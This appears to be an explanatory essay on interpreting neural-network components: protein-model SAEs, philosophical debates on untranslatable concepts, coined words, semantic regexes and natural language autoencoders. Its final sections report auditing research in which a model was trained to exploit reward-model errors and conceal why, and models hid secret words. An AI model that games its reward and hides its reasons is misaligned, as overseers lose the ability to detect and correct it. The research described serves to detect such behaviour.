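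SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights had no units that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Hundreds of their units did match a single amino acid, just as units in randomized language models tend to respond to single words. The matches to biological concepts therefore reflect what ESM-2 learned. This control is less informative about units that match nothing in Swiss-Prot, because they have no annotations to count in either network.

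For those units, Simon and Zou looked at groups with similar directions. One group had no Swiss-Prot labels, but its units responded to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. The shared protein family makes it credible that the group reflects real biology. Biologists already had a name for it, but the list of 433 concepts didn't include it. Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each unit based on 40 proteins, and they checked each description by using it to predict how strongly a protein would activate the unit.

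Other components may correspond to patterns that biologists haven't described. Experiments to identify short functional patterns in proteins are slow, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of such patterns in complex cells had only about 350 entries as of 2025. A missing annotation is therefore weak evidence that a component is meaningless, but it isn't evidence that the component is a new pattern, since noise has no annotation either.

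Biologists can test a component by experiment instead of relying only on human judgment. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* used SAE units to study which amino acids help small antibodies withstand heat. Some units were active at positions already known to matter, and others at positions nobody had characterized. The paper treats these as candidates and says that interpreting a unit still depends heavily on experts. But a biologist can change an amino acid at one of those positions, heat the protein and measure the result, whether or not the unit has a name. Large-scale comparison has also become easier because SAE activations for 6.8 billion proteins are now public, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026).

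The texture detector, the line counter and the enzyme group were all eventually described in existing words. These cases show that an unnamed component can be worth keeping. But a structure that nobody managed to describe would not have become a well-known success, so the cases can't show that every component could be described with the same effort.

### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the overlapping sets of human and machine concepts that Hewitt and colleagues described. People can learn to understand some of the machine-only concepts with effort, a good explanation or a suitable translation. The rest are alien concepts, which play a causal role in the model's computation but are "effectively untranslatable into Human-concept terms". If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability research can't fully succeed, however good its methods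 become.

The opposing conjecture, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism, has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behavior of an intelligence, provided that its knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that they can understand most of the important behavior. Both assume people have plenty of time, memory aids and other tools, so a labeler's failure to find a pattern in 40 passages is not a counterexample.

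Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the conjecture. They present it as an assumption that the field needs and ask other researchers to formalize and prove it. They motivate it by analogy with general-purpose computers, any of which can simulate any other. Perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class.

The analogy is of limited use without an account of understanding. A person with enough paper and time could simulate a network by doing every multiplication by hand, and still be unable to explain why it gives the output it does. The strong version is also hard to refute until the complexity class is defined, because a defender can claim that any counterexample falls outside it. The weak version depends on how one measures "most". An explanation might cover 95 percent of the variation in a network's activations and still miss the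 part responsible for the behavior someone cares about.

### Davidson and Nagel on what we cannot translate

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that it makes no sense to suppose that different cultures or eras could organize experience so differently that neither could express the other's thoughts. He first linked conceptual schemes to languages. If we can translate between two languages, their speakers share a scheme, so an alien scheme would require a language we can't translate.

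Next he asks what would make something count as such a language. The usual answer is that its sentences fit the world or the evidence. But for sentences to fit all the possible evidence is just for them to be true, so an alien scheme would be a set of sentences that are largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thinks we have no grip on that combination. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he holds that a theory of truth for a language has to yield statements such as this one:

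"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half is a translation of the German sentence. Without a translation, we would have nothing to put there, and Davidson sees no other way to say what truth in that language would be.

Davidson has a separate argument about languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose someone applies the word "yawl" to a boat that we would call a ketch. They may have a different concept, or they may have misjudged where the mast is. We can tell which only by assuming that they agree with us about most other things. So we can make sense of a local difference in concepts only against a background of agreement, and there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. Davidson concluded that we can't intelligibly say either that everyone shares one conceptual scheme or that people have different ones.

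Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument makes reality depend on what we happen to be able to think. He imagines a community of people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They can talk and reason about many things, but they can't understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that nothing lies beyond their concepts, that person would be wrong, and we can see why. Nagel then imagines beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds that community's. Those beings could correctly say that some things are beyond us. Nagel sees no reason why the things we can't conceive would disappear if those beings didn't exist but the world were otherwise the same.

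Nagel doesn't claim to have an example of something we can't conceive, and he couldn't have one. He argues that we can still speak of such things in general terms, just as the children could say that there might be facts they will never grasp. Davidson could answer that we know the children are missing something only because we can state what it is. That answer helps with the first step of Nagel's story, where adults are present, but not obviously with the last.

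### A component that matters and resists description

Suppose that removing a component reliably changes a model's output, but nobody can say what the component responds to. On Davidson's view, the ablation shows that the component affects the output, but not yet that the network has a concept. To credit the network with a concept, we would have to say when it applies the concept correctly and when it makes a mistake, and in saying that we would already be starting to translate the concept. On this view, a table of components should list this one as "not yet interpreted", since the label "untranslatable concept" would never be justified.

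Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt an account of representation from Jacqueline Harding that raises a similar difficulty. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the model mistake an input for one that has the property. The line counter meets all three conditions. When researchers substituted the wrong count, the model treated the line as longer or shorter than it was. Nobody can run the third check on an undescribed component, because there is no stated property for the model to be wrong about. An alien concept could exist under this definition, but it would be hard to confirm that it was a concept and not just a mechanism.

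Davidson's argument applies imperfectly to components, because it concerns speakers who hold beliefs and use whole languages, while a component is one part of a system that may or may not have beliefs. The argument about partial translation seems more applicable. A language model trained on human text has a great deal in common with its interpreters, which may let them identify an unfamiliar distinction by its relation to familiar ones. This is roughly how Gurnee and colleagues got from a line break to the character count.

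On Nagel's view, the component might belong to something that people will never grasp, though a failed label doesn't make that likely. A child in his story who couldn't follow an explanation couldn't tell from that alone whether the explanation was too deep or just confused. But the children could still notice that the adults' bridges stay up. People are in a similar position when a model predicts something they can measure but can't predict themselves, such as whether a protein will survive heating.

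That suggests a way to look for serious candidates without describing them first. The model should predict a measurable outcome better than people can, and ablating the component should remove much of that advantage. The component, or the region it belongs to, should return when researchers retrain the SAE and when they train a new model. People who have had time, tools and practice should still be unable to predict when it will be active. The concepts that four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero would fail the last condition. A component that met every condition would still be only a provisional candidate, because explanatory optimists set no deadline for understanding it.

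## Describing a component without an existing word

A component that no existing word fits still needs an entry in a list of results. A researcher can coin a word for it, write its pattern in formal notation, report what it does inside the network, or give its number and some examples. All four avoid using a label that doesn't fit, but they are harder to understand than a familiar word.

### Coining a word

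In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that a coined word, or neologism, is useful only if it has the right amount of detail. A word for one exact arrangement of chairs around a table would be too specific to be of much use, while "thing" is too general to convey much. They see the same extremes in interpretability research. A record of every calculation in a network is exact but too detailed to reuse, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind losing pieces for a better position" is too general to help anyone control or trust the program.

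They also expect coined words to reduce confirmation bias, since researchers hope to find humanlike concepts in networks. For example, they would write the network's version of "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine". This probably helps only a little, since readers can easily ignore a subscript. A meaningless string of letters would work better but be harder to remember.

Their method teaches the new word to a language model by training an embedding for it:

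1. Add a new token w to the model's vocabulary, with an embedding of its own.
2. Put w into ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a w answer". Pair each prompt x with a response y⁺ that shows the intended concept and a response y⁻ that doesn't.
3. Adjust the embedding of w to make the average loss L(x, y⁺, y⁻) as small as possible. The loss falls as the model comes to favor y⁺ over y⁻.

Nothing else in the model changes, so anyone who leaves w out of a prompt gets exactly the original model.

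In one experiment, a Gemma model never complied on the test questions when asked to ensure that its answers were 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words long. It complied much more often when "ensure" was replaced with a token trained on answers of the right length.

Another token stood for diversity. In the test, the model repeatedly guessed a number from 1 to 9, with each guess independent of earlier ones. Random guessing has a 69 percent chance of finding the number within ten attempts (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). The ordinary model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of success was about 20 percent even after 100 attempts. With the new token in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

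Both experiments teach a human concept to a machine, but concept discovery requires teaching a machine's concept to humans. To try this, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, modestly higher than the 3.2 it gave "extremely not good" ones. The researchers had to read the responses to learn what the word meant, and they described the good ones in ordinary English as effusive and rich in language.

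### Asking the model what the word means

A model can sometimes describe a word it has learned this way. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B. They then asked the model for synonyms of each word and for answers to twelve open-ended questions about it. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarized the answers as a longer description.

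To test a synonym or description, they put it in the prompt in place of the coined word. They measured how much of the gap between the model's ordinary behavior and the training examples it closed:

share closed = (new score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

| Concept | Coined word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
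| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The coined words average higher than the long descriptions only because of one concept, "like". Without it, the coined words average 90 percent and the descriptions 92 percent. That pattern is easy to put into English as "use the word 'like' often", but the summary left it out, so the averages don't show that a coined word can do what a long description can't.

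A description can also score well without having the same meaning. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful and often to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, which may explain the score of 127 percent, but they are quite different from a plausible answer that contains an error. The test measures whether a description produces the behavior, and several instructions can do that.

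A coined word may keep some associations from the existing word its embedding was copied from, which seems to be another reason some of the synonyms look odd. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and the model's synonyms for the trained word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself, though "precise" did shorten answers considerably. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". Training the same word from several starting points would show which parts of its meaning stay the same.

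The best-known result came from an informal experiment with a word coined for single-sentence answers. Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that has the same effect on models as the coined word, though to people the two seem unrelated.

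"Lack" closed about 65 percent of the gap. But "text" closed 60 percent in the main experiment, so part of the effect may come from putting an unexpected noun in that position, although "record" had no effect. A test with randomly chosen nouns would give a baseline. Google developed both models, so the transfer between them doesn't show that unrelated models share the synonym.

### When a coined word is worth the trouble

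Ordinary instructions often work as well as coined words. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for short answers and another, "~kidmode", for answers suited to schoolchildren. In Mistral 7B, the word for short answers closed 95.5 percent of the gap and a plain English instruction closed 94.8 percent. For child-friendly answers, the coined word closed 69 percent and the instruction 86 percent.

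When asked to describe "~kidmode" answers, the model sometimes made up words, including "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these words were attempts to produce "~kidmode" that failed because the model had never seen it in a response. An invented word is therefore not good evidence that a model has a concept people lack.

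Coined words are more useful for concepts that are hard to request in English. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The coined word produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for five examples in the prompt. Of the concepts in these experiments, this one comes closest to lacking an everyday name. However, the researchers defined all the concepts in advance, and none of the coined words stood for a component that an unsupervised method had found.

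New words also don't automatically work together. When Park and colleagues used their two words in one prompt, the score for child-friendliness fell from 69 to 23 percent of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, including on examples that showed several of the concepts at once. Requests using all three words then scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for prompts with examples. People can combine familiar words without this preparation, and easy combination was one of the main reasons for coining new words.

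### Writing the pattern in a formal notation

A component may have no name because its pattern combines several ordinary things in a way that no single word covers. Programmers describe patterns in text with regular expressions, a compact notation for saying which characters may follow which. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, extend this idea from characters to meanings. Their notation has three basic elements:

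- **Symbol** matches an exact string. [:symbol color:] matches only "color".
- **Lexeme** matches any form of a word. [:lexeme color:] also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- **Field** matches anything in a category. [:field color:] matches "red" and "blue".

These elements can follow one another, stand as alternatives, be optional, or apply only in a given context, such as politics. For example, one SAE unit in GPT-2 is active on times of day followed by "p.m.", which the notation expresses as

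[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]

A language model wrote such descriptions from activating examples, as it would free-text labels. They were about as accurate as free text by the usual scores and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two free-text methods. They were also more consistent. When the researchers described each unit five times from different samples of its examples, descriptions in the notation were identical 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 and 0 percent for the free-text methods. Consistency doesn't show that a description is right, since a labeler that wrote "noun" every time would be perfectly consistent.

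The user study tested whether a description lets people predict a unit's activity, which is a more useful test. Twenty-four AI experts read descriptions of 12 units. For each description, they wrote three phrases they expected to activate the unit and one near miss they expected not to. The score was the strongest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Participants scored as well or better with the notation than with free text on 9 of the 12 units. Everyone who saw the pattern above included "p.m." in their phrases, but one reader of the free-text version took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out.

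Boggust and colleagues chose units that already had accurate descriptions of both kinds, so the study doesn't show how well the notation works for units that are hard to describe. The notation's brevity could also mislead participants. One unit responded most strongly to days of the week within full sentences, but its description in the notation was only [:field days of the week:]. Many participants wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the unit only slightly.

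The notation helps when a pattern has familiar parts but no name of its own, such as a political title followed by a surname. Each field still needs the name of a category, so someone who has no word for the category can't fill it in. The published grammar also has no operator for "except", so it can't directly describe a unit that detects words starting with S except "short".

The grammar also depends on human judgment. The researchers surveyed thousands of units on Neuronpedia and added elements until they could describe every unit they examined, so a recurring pattern that nobody noticed could not have led to a new element.

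### Reading the weights

Another approach is to describe what a component does. *Automated interpretability* usually describes a unit using the inputs that activate it, but *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) adds descriptions based on the unit's effect on the output. Combining the two kinds gave the best results in tests of both inputs and outputs. Sometimes the combination also suggested a meaning that neither description had alone.

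These descriptions are still in words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) read a unit's role from the weights of the SAE and the language model, without a labeler or any text. Multiplying a unit's detecting weights by each token's embedding shows which input tokens tend to activate it, and multiplying its direction by the model's output weights shows which next tokens it makes more likely.

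They also look at attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. Each attention layer has several parts called heads. In each head, every position has a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and a position draws most on the positions whose keys best match its query. A unit's direction changes both lists in the next layer. If unit i contributes qᵢ to the query at one position and unit j contributes kⱼ to the key at another, their match is

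sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √n

where n is the length of each list. A high score means that when unit i is active at one position, that position tends to draw information from places where unit j is active.

The examples that activate a unit can't show where it directs the next layer's attention, because two units could be active on exactly the same words and direct attention to different places. Liu and Deng looked for units that would give more than 95 percent of a head's attention to just ten other units. They ablated each one where it was active, and ablated a comparison unit of similar strength at the same position. Across layers and models, the typical effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large for the selected units as for the comparison units.

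In Gemma 2, the number of these specialists also rose and fell every two layers, which matches the model's alternation between attention to nearby text and attention to the whole text. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such pattern. The roles therefore seem to reflect the network's structure and not just the SAE's.

Liu and Deng also used the weights to count "semantic" units. To qualify, a unit had to promote ten tokens with similar spellings and embeddings, and its effect had to be concentrated on a few tokens. About 24 percent of units qualified in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The rest aren't necessarily meaningless, because the share depends on the cutoffs. It ranged from about 50 percent with lenient cutoffs to 10 percent with strict ones, and the researchers set theirs at the middle values for one layer.

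The spelling rule also favors concepts that have a word. A unit that promotes "frozen", "freezing" and "freezer" does well on it, but one that promotes "dog", "horse" and "goat" would not, even though those animals belong together. Vocabulary therefore affected which units counted as meaningful, even though nobody wrote any labels.

The attention scores avoid this problem, but they are hard to read. They might show that unit 212 directs attention to units 40 and 977. This description uses no human concepts, and a reader learns little from it until someone has interpreted one of the three units. The scores also cover only the next layer. *Circuit Insights* (2025) applies a different weight-based method to transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation. It reports that the method doesn't capture units well when their activity depends on context, and those are often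 the units whose examples are hardest to summarize.

### Giving a number and some examples

The simplest alternative is to publish the component's number with a set of examples. This adds no interpretation beyond the choice of examples, but readers have to find the pattern themselves, and they can't easily search for the component or mention it in a sentence. A numbered component can later acquire a name, as happened in a case from medicine.

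In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict survival from microscope images of tumors. Facts that doctors already record, such as the patient's age and how far the cancer has spread, explained only 18 percent of the variation in its risk scores. The researchers therefore sorted image patches into 200 clusters, using activations from a separate network that judges how similar images are. The amounts of each cluster in a patient's images explained 73 to 80 percent of the variation. The clusters show what the risk scores track, but they aren't parts of the network that produced the scores, because they came from a different network.

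Cluster 72 had the strongest link to high risk. Pathologists who reviewed sample patches described small groups of abnormal-looking tumor cells among fat, and the researchers named the cluster the "tumor-adipose feature". To test whether people could recognize it, they showed five participants 200 patches, half of them from the cluster. The two pathologists classified 87.0 and 90.5 percent correctly. The three non-pathologists scored between 90.0 and 95.5 percent, so the task doesn't seem to have required a specialist's vocabulary.

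At about the same time, another group independently defined a similar feature called SARIFA, in which tumor cells touch fat cells at the tumor's edge, with no inflammation or scarlike tissue between them. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked how well SARIFA matched cluster 72. All 25 of the patches closest to the cluster's center met the definition of SARIFA, but only 16 of 25 randomly chosen patches from the cluster did. Of all 175 patches from the cluster, 67 percent met it.

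The label "SARIFA" would have been wrong for a third of the patches in cluster 72, often because other tissue lay between the tumor and the fat. Someone who looked only at the most typical examples would have missed this and concluded that the cluster and SARIFA were the same. Giving the cluster its own name kept the difference visible and made it possible to compare the two.

A network's grouping isn't better just because it is new, and the human category may still be the more useful one here. Among 138 patients without SARIFA, about 45 had the tumor-adipose feature, and their survival was not significantly worse. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact between tumor and fat is what matters. However, the sample is small, and some of these researchers had helped define SARIFA.

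### Whether a new word can escape the old ones

One objection to any coined term, such as "tumor-adipose feature", is that it has to be explained in existing words. If those words are enough, the new term is only an abbreviation. If they aren't, it is hard to see how anyone could understand the term.

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues grant that any concept may have a long description, but they argue that communication would suffer without short words. Without the word "house", for example, people could not easily form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". Convenience is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that a new word can express anything that a long enough description could not.

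People learn most words without definitions. The follow-up paper on neologism learning relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning comes from the contexts in which it occurs. Gemma learned the paper's coined words, including one for "more probable according to Gemini", from examples of their use, without definitions.

The chess study by Schut and colleagues suggests that people can also learn concepts from examples. The four grandmasters never received a name or definition for AlphaZero's concepts. For each concept, they tried four puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and the continuations it had calculated, then tried four new puzzles. The published percentages imply that they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing its moves and 24 of 52 afterward.

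All four players improved, although one solved only one more puzzle than before. Part of the gain may have another cause, because the puzzles varied in difficulty and no comparison group practiced on unrelated puzzles. Learning also sometimes failed. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson on a concept that involved valuing space over material, but missed its move in another puzzle afterward. The researchers think some concepts may need more examples.

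Many rules fit any finite set of examples, a weakness that Goodman described. Two readers could study the same patches or puzzles, use the same coined word, and mean different things by it. They would discover this only when they disagreed about a new case. The two pathologists in the tumor study agreed on 93.5 percent of patches, so they had learned nearly the same distinction, at least for patches like those in the test.

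Their agreement doesn't show whether the meaning came from the examples or from the name, which itself mentions tumor and fat. To find out, researchers could give one group only examples and near misses of a component, give another group only the best written description, and have both classify the same new cases. If the group with examples did clearly better, it would have learned something that the description left out, and a word learned from examples would be more than an abbreviation of that description.

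## Training a model to describe activations in words

The methods described so far find a component first and describe it in words afterward. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does both at once. It turns a whole activation into a short text and tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, so ordinary language replaces an SAE's list of directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev (2026) independently developed much the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

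An NLA produces a text for every activation. It has no components that recur across inputs, so researchers can't count how many lack a name. If the network represents a distinction that has no word, the text either approximates it or omits it, and a reader can't tell which.

### Two models and a round trip

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer, a full copy, receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation h in place of one token's embedding. It then writes a text z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, a copy that ends at the layer h came from, reads z. A learned formula converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a guess at h, written AR(z).

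With every activation scaled to length 1, training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the mean has an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA has 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

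The two halves learn from the same texts in different ways. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights so that its guesses move closer to the true activations. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output consists of whole words, which don't change by small amounts. It uses reinforcement learning instead. It writes several texts for the same activation, and each earns a reward, which in its basic form is

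r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

The update then makes texts that did better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

### What keeps the text readable

The loss does not require z to be English. The two halves could learn a code that people can't read, and the training would still succeed by this measure. In early experiments without a readable starting point, z became garbled in some runs even as the FVE rose.

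Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways. The first is a warm start. For each snippet of text, Claude Opus 4.5 lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the snippet's activation, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation from the list.

Claude never sees the activation, so these lists are guesses based on the text. The prompt suggests types of feature to consider, such as grammatical constraints, genre and the momentum of a story, and sets a length of about 5 to 15 words for each feature. These are categories a human reader would use, and the word limit favors concepts with short names, as word limits also do for labels written after discovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases. The style from this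 stage, short paragraphs with bold headings, persists through all the later training.

The second is a penalty for drifting away from the warm-started verbalizer. We can calculate how this affects the choice of words in a simplified case. Suppose the penalty has weight β and the reconstructor stays fixed. The best possible verbalizer then satisfies, for any two texts,

P(z₁) / P(z₂) = [P₀(z₁) / P₀(z₂)] × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

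where P₀ is a text's probability after the warm start. Suppose z₁ uses an unfamiliar term that fits the activation better, but was a million times less likely than z₂ at the start. It becomes equally likely only if its reward is higher by 13.8β, since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. An ideal labeler's prior expectations have the same effect under Bayes' rule, but here the researchers choose how strong it is.

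The penalty that keeps out a private code would also keep out a useful coined word. The reconstructor doesn't distinguish between them, because it can learn to decode either. Training the same NLA with several values of β would show how much of the wording depends on the penalty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the texts ordinarily mean.

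### Why the unexplained share is not the unnamed share

The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. It is tempting to conclude that people have words for 60 to 80 percent of what is in an activation. But the missing share has many possible causes:

- The text is too short. The limit is under 500 tokens for Claude and 150 for the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.
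- Training ended too soon. The FVE rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training would probably recover more.
- The verbalizer overlooks something that is easy to name.
- The reconstructor misreads a good description.
- The penalty rules out wording that would have worked.
- Part of the activation is noise.
- The model can't report the information. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to state the trigger, even though other methods can detect it.
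- People have no words for the information.

Chalnev's experiments show that a verbalizer can miss much of the information in an activation even when everyday words exist for it, as they do for languages and digits. A language model tried to identify the language of a passage from the verbalizer's texts and was right 50.7 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. A linear classifier reading the activations directly was right 99.5 percent of the time. Chalnev suspected that the verbalizer had trained on too little text in languages other than English, and adding multilingual text raised the language model's accuracy to 78.5 percent. In arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the verbalizer's texts never gave the exact answer, although a linear classifier could read its first digit from the activation every time.

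The FVE doesn't measure how much of an activation can be named either. The reconstructor is a copy of the model, so a text that quotes the input can lead it to recompute part of the activation. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line. If a text reproduced that line, the reconstructor could count the characters again, and the FVE would rise even though the text never mentioned a count. NLA texts do sometimes quote their input, but they are too short to reproduce a long one.

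False descriptions can also produce a high FVE. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B. One had an ordinary warm start, and the other was warm-started on "nonsense" that Claude wrote, which was related to each snippet but false. After the warm start, the FVE was 0.61 for the ordinary NLA and 0.33 for the other. By the end of training, they had reached 0.70 and 0.68.

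A few true words may explain much of this. Even when Claude was told to make everything up, it usually quoted the end of the snippet correctly, and an NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each ordinary description reached 0.67. If so, most of the text contributes little to reconstruction, and the FVE is almost no evidence of whether that part is accurate.

### From rabbit to mouse

Better evidence for NLAs comes from editing a text and watching what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, took the difference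 Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. The edit worked about half the time, with the model ending its line in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

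Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push may have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's texts so that even numbers earned a penalty instead. Adding the resulting difference at a single token made odd answers much more common than adding a random direction did. The edit acted on the model's representation of the reward rather than directly on a particular answer, though the behavior itself changed with small details of the prompt.

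The descriptions have also suggested explanations nobody had been looking for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Researchers testing a list of concepts chosen in advance would probably not have included the idea that the user was really Russian.

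### A planted cause that SAEs missed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 kinds of answer that reward models supposedly favor by mistake. Further training taught the model to give 47 of these kinds of answer, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal the reason. An automated auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the reward models' mistakes.

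Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the model's training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had a unit for chocolate in recipes but none for errors in reward models.

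The comparison between words and directions is confounded by the two methods' different exposure to the fictitious study. An SAE learns its directions only from the data it trains on, and this one trained on generic text that never mentioned the study. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents. The NLA also trained on generic text, but both its halves began as copies of the misbehaving model, so they had in effect already been trained on the study. Starting the NLA from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would show how much this matters. An NLA still helped when auditors could search all of the model's training data, because they looked mainly in the data from the later stages of training. It gave no benefit when they could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents, because they found the study almost immediately.

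Because of the head start, the verbalizer may also report what it learned in training instead of what the activation contains. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, largely rule this out for a simpler secret. They used twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever outputting it. They described these models' activations with NLAs trained on the original models, so the verbalizers couldn't have learned the secrets.

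They then looked only at positions where the models had read the same text, which contained none of the three words. The descriptions named a model's own word at 12 to 25 percent of these positions and another model's word at 2.8 percent at most. A verbalizer that only inferred the preceding text would have written the same descriptions for every model, so the differences must have come from the activations.

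These successes show that an NLA can find familiar concepts that a model uses without mentioning them. But rabbits, penalties, Russian, errors in reward models and the moon all have names, so none of these examples tests what an NLA does with a concept that has no name.

### Invented details

Many of the claims in NLA texts are false. In one of Chalnev's examples, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the NLA text describes Sarah giving away marbles. The verbalizer had apparently recovered something like "a female character gives someone a countable object". English prose has no compact way to say this, so the invented details may partly stand in for a more general description, which would make "Sarah" and "marbles" a kind of forced label.

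Zhang and Turner report that 64 percent of the claims Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes about a text's theme are accurate, compared with 28 percent of its claims about people or things in the text and 24 percent of its claims about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the NLA's descriptions for themes. They also trust claims more when they recur at several neighboring tokens, because such claims are more often true.

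They had expected training to reduce the false claims, because deleting a true claim usually hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on three smaller open models and had a language model check each claim against the source text. A combined measure of unsupported claims and poor writing rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released, 76 to 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a language model that saw only these descriptions could answer 79 to 86 percent of simple questions about the source, such as its topic or tense.

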